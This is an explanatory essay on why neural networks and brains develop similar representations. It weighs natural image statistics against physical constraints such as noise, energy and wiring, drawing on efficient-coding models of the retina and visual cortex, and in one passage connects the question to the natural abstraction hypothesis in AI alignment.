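# Physical constraints and environment statistics as causes of similar representations in brains and neural networks

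## The question and how the two explanations can be told apart

Neural networks trained on ordinary tasks, such as naming the object in a photograph, sometimes develop internal parts like those neuroscientists had already found in animal brains. The best-known case comes from vision. In the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, many neurons each respond to light and dark stripes at a particular angle in a small part of the view. A Gabor filter describes this response well. It is a wave multiplied by a bell curve, so its stripes fade out after a short distance. AlexNet, a 2012 network trained to sort labelled ImageNet photographs into categories, developed filters of much the same shape in its early layers, although its designers did not build them in. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) count this similarity among the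 core findings that a theory of brains and networks has to explain.

One explanation is that brains and neural networks form similar representations because they learn from similar input. Photographs and an animal's surroundings are both full of edges, so anything that learns from them will end up with edge detectors. The other explanation is that the similarity comes from physical limits on the system. Firing uses energy, so a brain can keep only a few neurons active at a time, and edge detectors can describe a scene with few active neurons.

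Both explanations have evidence even in this one case. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field searched for a code that could reconstruct patches of natural images while keeping most of its units silent, and the resulting features resembled Gabor filters. *Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2014) gives the biological interpretation that firing a few neurons uses less energy than firing many, which seems to support the physical-constraint explanation. But Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, trained a plain feedforward network with no explicit efficiency constraint on artificial data modelled on natural images, and its units still came to respond to small, contiguous parts of the input.

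### What can vary

A representation is the pattern of activity with which a brain or network encodes an input or a variable. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, specify a network model by its architecture, input statistics, objective and learning rule. Architecture is the fixed plan of layers, connections and operations. The objective is the quantity that training optimises, such as classification accuracy. Environment statistics are the regularities in the inputs, for instance that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. The list also needs physical constraints, which are limits or penalties on the system itself, such as energy use, wiring length, noise, the number of neurons and the fact that firing rates cannot be negative.

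Most of the models in this field fit one formula. The best representation r is the one that minimises

Eₚ[ L(r, x) ] + λ C(r)

Here x is an input, p is the distribution of inputs, and L is the task loss, which measures how badly the system does on x when it uses r. Eₚ averages that loss over the inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. C is a penalty on the representation, and λ sets how much the penalty counts against the task. In Olshausen and Field's case, L measures the error in the reconstructed image patch and C grows with the total activity of the units. A hard limit can be included by making C infinite for any r that breaks it. The architecture determines which r are possible. *Adaptation Properties Allow Identification of Optimized Neural Codes* (2020) gives much the same list for efficient coding, the theory that neurons carry as much useful information as their constraints allow: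 besides the stimulus distribution, a modeller must choose what can be optimised, how to measure performance and which constraints apply.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart because the formula's answer depends on both p and C. *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations* (2012) presents the problem in its simplest form, which is to find the best shapes, positions and heights of neurons' response curves, given how often each value of a stimulus occurs, N neurons and a budget of R spikes per second. Solving it requires both the frequencies and the budget.

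C is also ambiguous. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) describes the Olshausen and Field model in terms of probabilities. The model assumes that hidden causes follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most causes are at or near zero at any moment. The negative logarithm of one such distribution, the Laplace distribution, gives a penalty on total activity. The same term can be read either as a penalty on energy use or as an assumption that any given object contains only a few of the world's many features. So if the Gabor filters vanish when the term is removed, that isn't enough to show that energy explains them.

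### Four experiments

To separate the explanations, an experimenter can change p and keep C, change C and keep p, or change both. Nobody can switch off a brain's energy costs, so experimenters make these changes in artificial networks and compare the results with the brain. Changing p alone means training the same network under the same costs on different inputs, such as noise instead of photographs. Changing C alone means keeping the photographs and dropping, adding or reweighting the cost. In the table, "world" stands for the view that environment statistics suffice and "limits" for the view that physical constraints do.

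| | Brain-like cost C | C removed or replaced |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural inputs p** | World: resemblance. Limits: resemblance. | World: resemblance stays. Limits: resemblance goes. |
| **Altered inputs p** | World: resemblance goes. Limits: resemblance stays. | World: no resemblance. Limits: no resemblance. |

Most published resemblances fall in the top-left cell, which can't distinguish the two views. Both views make the same prediction for the bottom-right cell, but it supplies the baseline. A network with the wrong inputs and no physical constraints may still score well above chance, and neither cause would explain that part of the score. Yamins and Nayebi note that untrained networks with random filters often score well above chance.

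*Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* reports a comparison along the top row. With natural image patches and a heavy-tailed prior, the model produces localised, oriented fields like those of V1. With a bell-curve (Gaussian) prior on the same patches, its fields spread across the whole patch, so changing C changed the result. Lufkin and colleagues' network has no explicit efficiency term, which places it in the right-hand column, but it still developed localised fields. Earlier work in that setting had traced localisation to non-Gaussian statistics, roughly the sharp, sparse structure that separates images from smooth random fields.

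These two results are compatible. Under a Gaussian prior, the linear model's best solution depends only on correlations between pairs of pixels, which aren't enough to specify an edge. The sparse penalty makes the model sensitive to image structure beyond these correlations, and a nonlinear network can become sensitive to it in another way. The penalty alone would not produce edge detectors. White Gaussian noise has the same statistics in every direction of pixel space, so a set of edge detectors would score no better on it than the same set rotated at random in that space.

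A column can also mislead because ordinary networks are rarely free of constraints. "No biological constraints" usually means that nobody added any on purpose. For example, AlexNet's units, like neurons, never have negative outputs, and its training included a mild penalty on large weights.

### Why there is no percentage

When the environment statistics p and the constraints C interact, their contributions can't be split into percentages, such as 70 percent from the world and 30 percent from physical limits. A small example shows why. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) consider two neurons that carry two independent quantities, each ranging from −1 to 1. In the "pure" code, each neuron carries one quantity. In the "mixed" code, one neuron carries their sum and the other their difference, both divided by √2. A downstream reader can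 recover both quantities equally well from either code.

Now forbid negative firing, and count energy as average squared activity. Each neuron needs a baseline high enough to keep it at or above zero at its lowest point. If the two quantities vary independently and evenly, their joint values fill a square. The pure code then needs a baseline of 1 per neuron, while the mixed code needs √2, because both quantities sometimes reach their extremes together. Total energy comes to about 2.67 for the pure code and 4.67 for the mixed one. If the joint values fill a disc instead, the quantities are never extreme together, both codes need a baseline of 1, and both cost 2.5. Without the ban on negative firing no neuron needs a baseline at all, and the codes cost the same in either world. The energy saved by coding purely is therefore:

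| | Negative firing allowed | Negative firing forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint values fill a square** | 0 | 2 |
| **Joint values fill a disc** | 0 | 0 |

The share of the saving credited to the inputs depends on the order in which the two changes are made. In the bottom-left cell, forbidding negative firing does not change the saving. Switching to the square then raises it to 2, so the inputs get all the credit. If the switch to the square comes first, the constraint gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives a 50–50 split, but only because of the averaging rule, which would give the same split for any two causes that have an effect only together.

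Assigning each cause a share of the resemblance does make sense when the two effects simply add up, so that changing C shifts the result by the same amount whatever p is. Even then, the shares apply only to the particular changes that were made. Replacing photographs with white noise is an enormous change in p, while halving an energy penalty is a modest change in C, so comparing their effects will overstate the environment's role. Narrower questions have definite answers, such as whether the resemblance survives without a given constraint and over what range of inputs that constraint matters.

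Another problem is that a modeller who already knows how the neurons respond can try different choices of C until one reproduces those responses, and the result will look like a derivation. The longest dispute over this post hoc selection concerns grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves about.

### Similar in what respect

Two systems can resemble each other in the tuning of single neurons (what makes each cell fire), in population geometry (which inputs produce nearby patterns of activity across all the cells and which produce distant ones), or in spatial layout (where cells of each kind sit in the tissue). Two systems can match in some of these ways but not others. Shuffling the neurons' positions destroys the layout but leaves tuning and geometry unchanged. The pure and mixed codes above have identical geometry, since one is a rotation of the other,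 but completely different tuning.

Different constraints act at different levels. Whittington and Dorrell sort them by the symmetry they break, where a symmetry is a change to the neurons that leaves the computation unchanged. Penalties on energy use fix the scale of activity. Requiring firing rates to be nonnegative removes the freedom to rotate the activity, so it can affect single-neuron tuning. Penalties on wiring remove the freedom to swap neurons, which produces layout. A task that only requires the information to be linearly readable fixes none of these. So a match in geometry could easily come from a shared world and a shared task, but a match in layout is hard to explain without some penalty on distance.

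Researchers measure similarity in several ways. In each they show the same M inputs to both systems and record the activity.

- *Fitted linear prediction* looks for weights that turn the network's activity into the brain's. With activity tables X and Y, one row per input, it finds the matrix B that makes XB as close as possible to Y, then checks the fit on inputs held out from the fitting. Brain predictivity usually means a score of this kind.
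- *Representational similarity analysis*, or RSA, fits nothing. For each system it builds an M-by-M table of how different the responses to every pair of inputs are, then correlates the two tables. Rotating a population's activity leaves its distances alone, so RSA is a measure of geometry.
- *Matching of single units* pairs each unit in one system with a counterpart in the other and asks how well the pairs correlate. "Soft" matching lets a unit split its match when the systems differ in size.

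Brain data also need a noise ceiling, the highest predictivity possible given the noise in the recordings. A neuron does not respond identically each time the same picture is shown. If 60 percent of the variance in its recorded responses repeats from one showing to the next, a perfect model of the cell could explain at most 60 percent, and a model that explains 45 percent has captured three quarters of the explainable variance. Reaching the ceiling is weaker evidence for a model than it seems, though, because the score depends on the fit as well as on the model.

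Fitting a free linear map between two systems can hide their differences, because the map can stretch, rotate or ignore parts of a representation to improve the match. Doerig and colleagues point out that the original form of this method allows one network unit to account for thousands of brain cells, or low-level network features to account for a high-level brain area. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) compared networks with recordings from macaque visual cortex. Some networks used convolution and others used attention, but after training on ImageNet their regression scores were nearly equal, even though the brain can't be using all of those operations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studied the problem in deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. How well one network's hidden layer predicted another's depended mainly on whether their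 internal solutions were specific to the task, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function.

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) compared the measures in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*. They grouped 35 vision models trained on the same ImageNet data into families by architecture and training method. A useful measure should rate models within a family as more alike than models from different families. They scored this with d′, the gap between the average similarities within and between families, divided by the typical spread. RSA scored 3.95, soft matching 3.59, Procrustes alignment (which permits only rotations and reflections) 2.96, and free linear prediction 2.09. The ordering was broadly the same for human brain scans, where the task was to tell visual areas apart across four people.

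Linear prediction may be picking up something these families share, a possibility Wu and colleagues leave open. It is also reasonable to allow some flexibility. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) observes that even a model that processes things much as people do is unlikely to match them completely without any fitting, and that people differ from one another. In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova (2022) proposes estimating how complex each map is instead of dividing maps into linear and nonlinear. That seems right, because the same score is more impressive from a simpler map.

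Yamins and Nayebi prove that for hard enough tasks the choice of similarity measure doesn't matter much. If two networks match up to a linear map at two adjacent layers, and the nonlinearity of the units the task requires has a real effect on the next layer, then at least a fraction m/d of the first layer's units have a one-to-one partner in the other network. Here d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number of working nonlinear units that can do the task. For a task that needs 80 units, this guarantees partners for at least 80 percent of the units in a layer of 100, but only 8 percent in a layer of 1,000.

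A further theorem extends the match back through earlier layers, provided the networks are minimal, which roughly means free of redundant units. So the argument that hard tasks cause convergence also depends on a limit on network size. The task and its inputs set m, and a constraint on the number of neurons keeps d close to m. Brains contain many neurons, and whether they are minimal in this sense is an open question, as Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge.

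### What the answer would say about the world

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), shows most clearly why the question matters. Wentworth claims that for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits in a summary much smaller than the system. A gear contains a vast number of moving atoms, for example, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle. He also claims that these summaries are the concepts people use in daily life, and that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones. If he is right, an AI system's concept of a tree should be close to ours, which would make it much easier to tell the system what we care about.

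Similar representations in brains and neural networks look like support for the idea that the world offers one natural summary, but how much support they give depends on why they are similar. To use invented figures, suppose the chance of agreement is 90 percent if the world offers one natural summary. If the world instead offers many equally good summaries, but both systems share a limit that picks out the same one, the chance might be 80 percent. Seeing them agree would then tell us almost nothing about which kind of world we live in. If they share no such limit, the chance might be only 10 percent, and the same agreement would favour one natural summary by nine to one. Similarly, two thermometers from one faulty batch may agree because they share a defect, so their agreement is weak evidence that the reading is correct. The reason for the similarity also matters in debates about whether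 AI models converge on one picture of reality (the Platonic representation hypothesis) or agree only as far as their circumstances overlap (the Umwelt hypothesis).

The natural abstraction hypothesis also relies partly on a constraint. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth explains that networks should use natural abstractions because they cannot pass around enough information to track every molecule. A simulation that could do so would not need the concept "tree". Any machine we could build in the foreseeable future will face this limit, so agreement that depends on it should extend to most minds. Narrower constraints, such as non-negative firing rates or the need to keep axons short, may produce agreement that does not extend to systems without them.

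Readers immediately raised a version of this worry. One commenter under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* wrote that a natural concept must depend mostly on the thing it describes, rather than on evolutionary history or "biological implementation", and found this more plausible for trees than for justice. The same commenter noted that when even the small summary is too big for a mind to hold, what the mind should discard depends on what it values. Another commenter preferred to treat abstraction as minimising a reconstruction error plus some other term, which is the same loss-plus-cost formula, and doubted that useful abstractions are unique.

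Wentworth replied that minds need not all use the same abstractions, and that islanders who never see snow will have no concept of it. He claims that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so there is no second concept of snow arbitrarily close to the first. If he is right, gradually weakening a physical constraint on a network should either leave each of its concepts unchanged or remove it entirely. A concept that changed smoothly into a different one would be evidence against his claim.

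## Early vision: receptive fields from image statistics, noise and limited capacity

Vision is a good place to start varying the two causes because researchers can measure both. They can measure the statistics of natural scenes from photographs and count the cells and nerve fibres in the eye. The human eye has about 100 million photoreceptors, but only about a million nerve fibres leave it. Efficient coding, an idea that the psychologist Fred Attneave (1954) and the neuroscientist Horace Barlow (1961) took from telephone engineering, connects the two causes. Barlow proposed that the retina saves spikes by firing less for expected inputs than for unexpected ones.

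*Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* (Price and Gavornik, 2022) gives a small example of how an efficient code saves bits. A source sends the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/12. Its entropy, the lowest average number of bits per letter that any code can reach, is 1.73. A code that uses two bits for every letter wastes 13.5 percent of them. A code with one bit for A, two for B and three each for C and D averages 1.75 bits and wastes about 1 percent. Images are far more redundant than this source, because neighbouring points usually have nearly the same brightness. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, cites early studies by television engineers who put the redundancy of natural images well above 90 percent.

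Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, list four ingredients of an efficient-coding model. The objective, the constraint or cost, and the input statistics are the L, C and p of the general formula. The fourth ingredient, an assumed form for the neuron's response, limits the possible representations r. In the classic model, the objective is to transmit as much information about the image as possible, the constraints are noise and a limit on output power, and the input is natural scenes. Each neuron is a linear filter, meaning its response is a weighted sum of the light at nearby points.

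### Deriving the retinal filter

The model has to explain the receptive fields of retinal ganglion cells, the neurons whose fibres form the optic nerve. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the view it responds to, together with the weight it gives to each point there. Many ganglion cells have a centre-surround field, in which light in a small central spot excites the cell and light in the ring around it inhibits it, or the reverse.

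Any image is a sum of light-dark waves, from broad ones that span the scene to fine ones that carry detail. A wave's spatial frequency f is its number of cycles per degree of the visual field. David Field's measurements in the 1980s showed that the power of natural scenes falls off roughly as

S(f) = A / f²

where A depends on how bright and contrasty the scenes are.

Suppose first that the incoming image has no noise. The filter multiplies each frequency by a gain G(f), so the output power at that frequency is G²S. Total output power has a limit, and the nerve adds the same small noise at every frequency. The information that a frequency carries grows only with the logarithm of its power, so moving power from a strong frequency to a weak one gains more than it loses, until all frequencies have equal power. G²S must then be constant, which gives

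G(f) ∝ 1/√S(f) = f/√A

The filter's gain doubles with each doubling of frequency. This is usually called whitening because the output, like white noise, has equal power at every frequency. Atick derives the same filter differently, by minimising the statistical dependence between the outputs of different cells.

The gain is zero at f = 0. *Ambitions for theory in the physics of life* (2024) explains that such a filter acts roughly as a differentiator, with a large output at a sharp edge and a small one where the light is nearly uniform. To ignore uniform light, a cell needs positive and negative weights that sum to zero, such as −½, 1 and −½ on three neighbouring receptors. In two dimensions, this pattern becomes a centre with an opposing surround.

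Whitening does not fully determine a receptive field. It fixes the gain at each spatial frequency but not the phase, and any rotation of a whitened set of outputs is also whitened. To get the centre-surround shape, Atick also assumes that all cells use the same weights, shifted across the retina, and that each cell takes input only from nearby receptors. The derivation therefore already includes a limit on wiring, as part of the assumed form of the neuron.

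Now add noise of power N to the incoming image, equally strong at every frequency. The whitening filter would amplify fine detail the most, which is exactly where the signal is weakest and the noise isn't. Atick and Redlich (1990), in *Towards a Theory of Early Visual Processing*, showed that noise leads to a very different strategy from plain redundancy reduction. In Atick's later version, the retina smooths the image before whitening it. The smoothing step has gain √(S/(S + N)), which is close to 1 where the signal dominates and close to 0 where the noise does. If noise added after this step is as strong as the input noise, and blur in the eye's optics is negligible, the whole filter simplifies to

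G(f) = √S / (S + N) = √A f / (A + N f²)

This gain rises in proportion to f at low frequencies, falls as 1/f at high frequencies, and peaks at f = √(A/N), where signal and noise are equal. With A = 100 and N = 1, the peak is at 10 cycles per degree. Raising N to 100 moves the peak down to 1 cycle per degree.

| Spatial frequency (cycles per degree) | Gain relative to peak, N = 1 | Gain relative to peak, N = 100 |
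|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 2% | 20% |
| **1** | 20% | 100% |
| **10** | 100% | 20% |
| **100** | 20% | 2% |

A receptive field has a limited width, so spatial frequencies below some floor have little effect on it. If that floor is around 1 cycle per degree, the filter for noisy input only declines as frequency rises above it. The cell then averages the light from neighbouring receptors and loses its inhibitory surround.

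Recordings from cats and monkeys show that ganglion cells make this change as the light dims, switching from a filter with a peak to plain averaging. Signal power grows with the square of the light level, but noise power from the random arrival of photons grows only in proportion to the light level. In light a hundred times dimmer, signal power therefore falls to the level of the noise at a tenth of the spatial frequency. Atick fixed every parameter that does not depend on brightness and then predicted human contrast sensitivity at a series of light levels, and the curves agreed well with measurements from 1967. In *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, Atick and Redlich (1992) predict more specifically that contrast sensitivity should not depend on the light level at low spatial frequencies (Weber's law), but should grow with the square root of the light level at high ones (the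 De Vries–Rose law).

Recordings from single neurons fit the theory less well than measurements from human observers do, since the peak shifts less with brightness. *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace* (2016) tested whitening in 152 ganglion cells from salamander retinas, using natural movies. The cells' output spectrum was flatter than that of natural scenes but not flat, and the evidence suggested that the cells transmitted only the strongest components of the movies. We would expect both findings if the retina stops whitening where noise dominates, but they don't show that noise is the reason.

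### Why image statistics and noise are hard to separate

Suppose the signal power and the noise power both rise by a factor c. The filter becomes √(cS)/(cS + cN), which is the old filter divided by √c, so its shape does not change. This result does not depend on the simplifications above. *Closed-loop estimation of retinal network sensitivity reveals signature of efficient coding* (2016) describes a more general model with noise before and after the filter and a cap on total output power, which can be interpreted as a limit on metabolic energy use. In that model, if signal and input noise power both rise by c, dividing the filter's gain by √c keeps the output, the information it carries and its power the same.

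So a high-contrast world seen through noisy receptors can produce the same filter shape as a low-contrast world seen through less noisy ones. The position of the peak depends on the ratio A/N, so it makes no sense to ask how much of it is due to A. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the environment and the constraints are separable causes.

However, the argument applies only to a common scale factor, not to the form of the spectrum. If power fell as 1/f instead of 1/f², the gain at low frequencies would rise by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2 with each doubling of f, and no level of flat noise could turn one slope into the other. According to Atick, the statistics of natural scenes completely determine the shape of the full model's filter at low frequencies. At high frequencies, the eye's optics and the smoothing step determine it, and the scene spectrum has no effect. The two influences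 trade off only at intermediate frequencies.

The best filter depends on the signal and noise spectra separately, not only on their ratio. If signal power were the same at every frequency and noise grew as f², the signal-to-noise ratio at each frequency could match that of natural scenes with flat noise. But the best filter's gain would be highest at f = 0 and fall as f increased, so the filter would have no surround. If signal and noise were both flat, G would be the same at every frequency, and the best receptive field would be a single receptor.

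Shan, Tong and Cottrell (2016), in *A Single Model Explains both Visual and Auditory Precortical Coding*, simulated a model that compresses image patches as accurately as possible while capping each unit's average output power and penalising connections between receptors and units. Trained on natural images, the model learned centre-surround filters and kept 99.2 percent of the variance that principal component analysis (PCA, the best linear compression) keeps, even though 96.3 percent of its connection weights were exactly zero. Training on white noise produced filters that each picked out one pixel. Training on noise with the power spectrum of natural scenes but no other structure produced essentially the same filters as training on natural images.

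Dropping the connection penalty also removes the result, because ordinary PCA connects every unit to every pixel and its features are waves that cross the whole patch. The accuracy requirement selects the set of patterns the units jointly cover, and the penalty then selects one arrangement among the many that cover it equally well. In white noise without a penalty, no set of features is better than any rotation of it. The four cases fill the kind of table drawn in the previous section:

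| | Penalty on connections | No penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural images** | Centre-surround filters | Waves across the whole patch |
| **White noise** | Single pixels | No preferred features |

Centre-surround filters appear in only one of these combinations, so in this model they need both the statistics and the constraint. Other constraints may work as well as this one. Graham, Chandler and Field (2006), in *Can the theory of "whitening" explain the center-surround properties*, had already objected that the whitening account conflates two separate hypotheses. According to Shan and colleagues, Graham and colleagues concluded that explaining the retina's linear properties requires at least decorrelation, equal activity across cells, and a limit on the size or number of connections.

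An experimenter can separate the effects of A and N by dimming the lights, which changes their ratio by a known amount, or by measuring the noise directly. *Thinking about the brain* (Bialek, 2002) recounts experiments from the 1940s that put the number of photons a person needs to see a flash at about five to seven. Near that limit, much of the noise is the randomness of photon arrival, which is a property of light and would affect any eye or camera. The eye also adds noise of its own. A molecule of rhodopsin, the light-sensitive pigment, activates spontaneously only about once in a thousand years, but a single receptor holds a billion of them and so sends about one false signal a minute. The filter depends only on the total N, so it is the same however one divides the noise between the world and the body.

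The input statistics also depend partly on the animal. Virgili and Marre point out that animals in the same place receive different images because their eyes, postures and movements differ. The eye's optics blur the image before it reaches any neuron, and an animal that looks towards the horizon sees sky in one half of its view and ground in the other. Some ganglion cells respond to motion in a particular direction. The speeds that drive them best differ between mice and rabbits when measured on the retina but match when measured across the visual field, because the same movement produces faster motion on the retina of the rabbit's larger eye.

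Atick compares colour vision in two species with different inputs. In macaques the red and green receptors peak only about 30 nanometres apart, so their signals are nearly the same. In goldfish the gap is about 90 nanometres. If the two signals have correlation r, their sum has power proportional to 1 + r and their difference has power proportional to 1 − r. Atick takes r = 0.85 for the primate, which leaves the colour difference with 8 percent of the power of the sum, and r = 0.2 for the goldfish, which leaves it with 67 percent. In goldfish both the sum and the difference are strong enough for whitening, so the model gives both centre-surround fields. In primates the model averages the weak colour difference instead, and sharing the sum and difference evenly between nerve fibres produces cells with, for instance, a red centre and a green surround. Physiologists find the predicted kinds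 of cell in each animal.

The values of r are assumptions, so the agreement is only qualitative. The example also shows that physical constraints and environment statistics can be hard to separate over evolutionary time. The overlap of the pigments is a physical property of the receptors, but Atick attributes it to habitat. On this account, most of the information in a forest lies in a narrow band of wavelengths that calls for dense sampling, while water absorbs part of the spectrum and favours receptors spread further apart in wavelength.

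### What the cost of spikes adds

A linear filter can have negative outputs, but a neuron can't fire a negative number of spikes. Retinas therefore divide the signal between ON cells, which fire when the light in their centre increases, and OFF cells, which fire when it decreases. Shan and colleagues' model can't explain this division, because flipping the sign of any filter doesn't change the model's score.

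Using both ON and OFF cells can reduce the number of spikes needed to transmit the same information. If light is equally likely to be dark, medium or bright, two ON cells can distinguish the three levels when one fires for medium and bright light and the other only for bright. They are active two thirds and one third of the time, so one cell is active on average. An OFF cell that fires for dark and an ON cell that fires for bright can also distinguish the three levels, but each is active only one third of the time, for an average of two thirds of a cell. *Efficient population coding of sensory stimuli* (Shao, Meister and Gjorgjieva, 2023) proves more generally that when a population of ON and OFF cells encodes one quantity, the information transmitted does not depend on how many cells are of each kind, but an equal split needs the fewest spikes. The result holds for different kinds of noise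 and different response curves.

The advantage of having both kinds of cell is one of the few results that a constraint, here the need to limit spikes, can explain almost entirely. The argument relies only on the bands being equally likely, so it works for any distribution of light levels. That distribution determines where the thresholds go.

In real retinas, OFF cells are often smaller and more numerous than ON cells. Yan Karklin and Eero Simoncelli reproduced this in 2011 with a model that maximised information about natural images under input noise, output noise and a penalty on firing. In Shao and colleagues' model, a penalty on spikes alone favours equal numbers, so the imbalance probably comes from the natural images, although the two models differ in other ways too. When Karklin and Simoncelli removed the noise but kept the images, their model produced oriented filters like those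 of the visual cortex instead of centre-surround ones, so the same images can produce either kind of receptive field.

Each type of ganglion cell tiles the retina in a mosaic, and the centres of the ON and OFF mosaics lie further apart than chance would place them. Suva Roy and colleagues derived this arrangement from efficient coding in 2021. In the same year, Na Young Jun and colleagues found that the best arrangement switches between aligned and offset mosaics, depending on both the noise level and the image statistics.

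Balasubramanian and Berry (2001), in *Metabolically Efficient Codes in The Retina*, directly tested the role of the energy that spikes use. A neuron would transmit the most information at around 100 spikes per second, but salamander ganglion cells fire between one and five. They recorded 12 cells of one OFF type while a screen flickered at random. The cells fired in short bursts of one to eight spikes, and the researchers repeated the same flicker to measure how reliably each burst recurred. They concluded from a simulation of the cell's ion currents that the energy a burst uses rises linearly with its number of spikes.

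Without noise, the code that transmits the most information per unit of energy uses each symbol with probability proportional to e^(−βE), where E is the energy it requires and β is a constant. Each extra spike should then make a burst rarer by the same factor. Most of the cells used single spikes less often than this predicts. Single spikes were also less reliable, and the predicted distribution closely matched the recorded one once the calculation included the measured noise. The model predicted too many large bursts when it included noise but not energy use, and it missed the shortage of small bursts when it included energy use but not noise.

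Balasubramanian and Berry fitted the energy a spike uses relative to silence, rather than measuring it, and they fitted it separately for each cell using the burst sizes they wanted to explain. Cells with a higher fitted energy per spike fired less, as an efficient code would require, but a cell that fires sparingly will tend to get a high fitted value in any case. The dips at unreliable burst sizes are better evidence, because the fitted energy use changes smoothly with burst size and could not produce them without the measured noise.

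### A narrow layer in an image classifier

Image classifiers such as AlexNet develop edge detectors in their first layers but usually skip the centre-surround stage that comes first in animals. In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) asked whether the optic nerve could explain the difference. They trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, to classify greyscale photographs. To imitate the nerve's limited capacity, they reduced the number of channels in the second layer, where a channel is one filter's output across the whole image. With this bottleneck, units in the narrow layer developed centre-surround fields and units in the layers after it developed oriented ones, as in animals. Without the bottleneck, the early layers had oriented fields.

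The experiment changed C while keeping the images and the task the same. Its training objective included neither information transmission nor a penalty on spikes. A plausible reason for the result is that an edge detector covers only one orientation, so a layer of edge detectors needs many channels. A round filter passes on edges of every orientation, and later layers can separate them. If that is right, a shortage of channels produces centre-surround fields for a different reason than noise does in Atick and Redlich's theory, and finding such fields in an animal doesn't show which constraint produced them.

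Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, extended the work to colour and replaced visual inspection of the filters with an automatic test, which counts a unit as opponent if some stimuli push its response above its baseline and others push it below. Across 2,490 trained networks in nine settings, a bottleneck made almost all units in the narrow layer opponent in both space and colour, while units in the next layer became non-opponent. Deep networks with tight bottlenecks learned a simple code that set colour channels against each other, whereas shallow networks without a bottleneck learned a complicated nonlinear code, with no clear order of cell types from layer to layer.

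Lindsey and colleagues also found that the early units were close to linear when many layers followed the bottleneck, but became nonlinear detectors of particular features when few layers did. They compared this with the difference between primates and mice. The most common ganglion cell in humans is nearly linear, but the most common one in mice is a nonlinear detector that may warn of predators overhead. Primates and mice also lead different lives and see different scenes, so the comparison between species is weak evidence on its own. Slapik (2025), in a follow-up on network depth, notes that artificial networks avoid this problem because researchers can train them all on the same images and task.

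The division of ganglion cells into types may owe more to the input. Primate retinas have a fast pathway for coarse detail (magnocellular) and a slower one for fine detail (parvocellular). Shan and colleagues' model split its units in the same way when they trained it on nature films. The split also appeared with ordinary PCA, which has no penalty on connections, so they concluded that it comes from the statistics of the films. *The emergence of multiple retinal cell types through efficient coding*, by Ocko, Lindsey and colleagues, also derives several cell types from natural movies. However, efficient coding still accounts for far fewer types than real retinas contain. Virgili and Marre give counts of at least 32 types in the mouse and between 23 and 32 in the macaque. They suspect that nearly linear models make some types look alike even though those types respond quite differently to natural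 scenes.

### Edge detectors in the cortex

The retinal results depend almost entirely on the power spectrum. *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics* (2013) explains that the power spectrum completely describes the correlations between pairs of pixels, while higher-order structure lies in the phases, which determine how the image's component waves line up. An edge is where waves of many frequencies change from dark to light together. Scrambling a photograph's phases preserves its power spectrum but turns the picture into a cloud-like pattern.

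PCA reconstructs photographs more accurately than any other linear method with the same number of components, but it uses only pairwise correlations, so it misses edges. Olshausen and Field's sparse coding finds them, and so does independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for features whose strengths vary as independently as possible. In 1997 Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski trained an ICA network on natural scenes and obtained filters that each had a particular position and orientation. Image classifiers develop similar filters when trained to name objects. Harris and colleagues also cite a network that Sidney Lehky and Sejnowski trained in 1988 to judge the curvature of simple computer-generated surfaces. It developed orientation-selective units without any training on photographs.

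This agreement between different objectives is good evidence that many kinds of learner will discover edges in the input, including those with no energy budget, such as ICA and standard classifiers. But the methods are not fully independent. Sparse coding and ICA become the same calculation when there are as many features as pixels, there is no noise, and both methods assume that features are usually near zero.

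Image statistics alone don't determine where in the brain edge detectors should be. Shan and colleagues note that ICA on natural sounds gives filters like those of the auditory nerve, which comes before the cortex, while ICA on images gives filters like those in the cortex. It would be odd for the brain to use the same strategy at such different stages. Shan and colleagues' model gives retina-like filters for images and nerve-like filters for sounds, so it matches comparable stages of the two senses. For vision, Lindsey and colleagues' bottleneck suggests that edge detectors come late because the optic nerve lacks the capacity to carry their output.

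### Changing what an animal sees

Experimenters can also change the input statistics of a living brain. In 1970 Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper raised kittens in darkness except for a few hours a day inside a drum painted with either vertical or horizontal stripes. They found hardly any cortical neurons tuned to the orientation that a kitten had not seen. In 1999 Frank Sengpiel and colleagues imaged larger areas of cortex and reported a weaker effect. Cats raised with stripes of one orientation still had neurons for all orientations, though the familiar one took up as much as twice the usual area.

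A sparse coding model trained only on vertical stripes would not develop horizontal detectors, so the surviving ones must have another source. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found orientation-selective cells in kittens with no visual experience. Evolution may have built in the effect of past environments. Also, before an animal can see, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across its retina, and their correlations can train the cortex much as images would. In that case, p in the formula describes activity generated by the body rather than the outside world.

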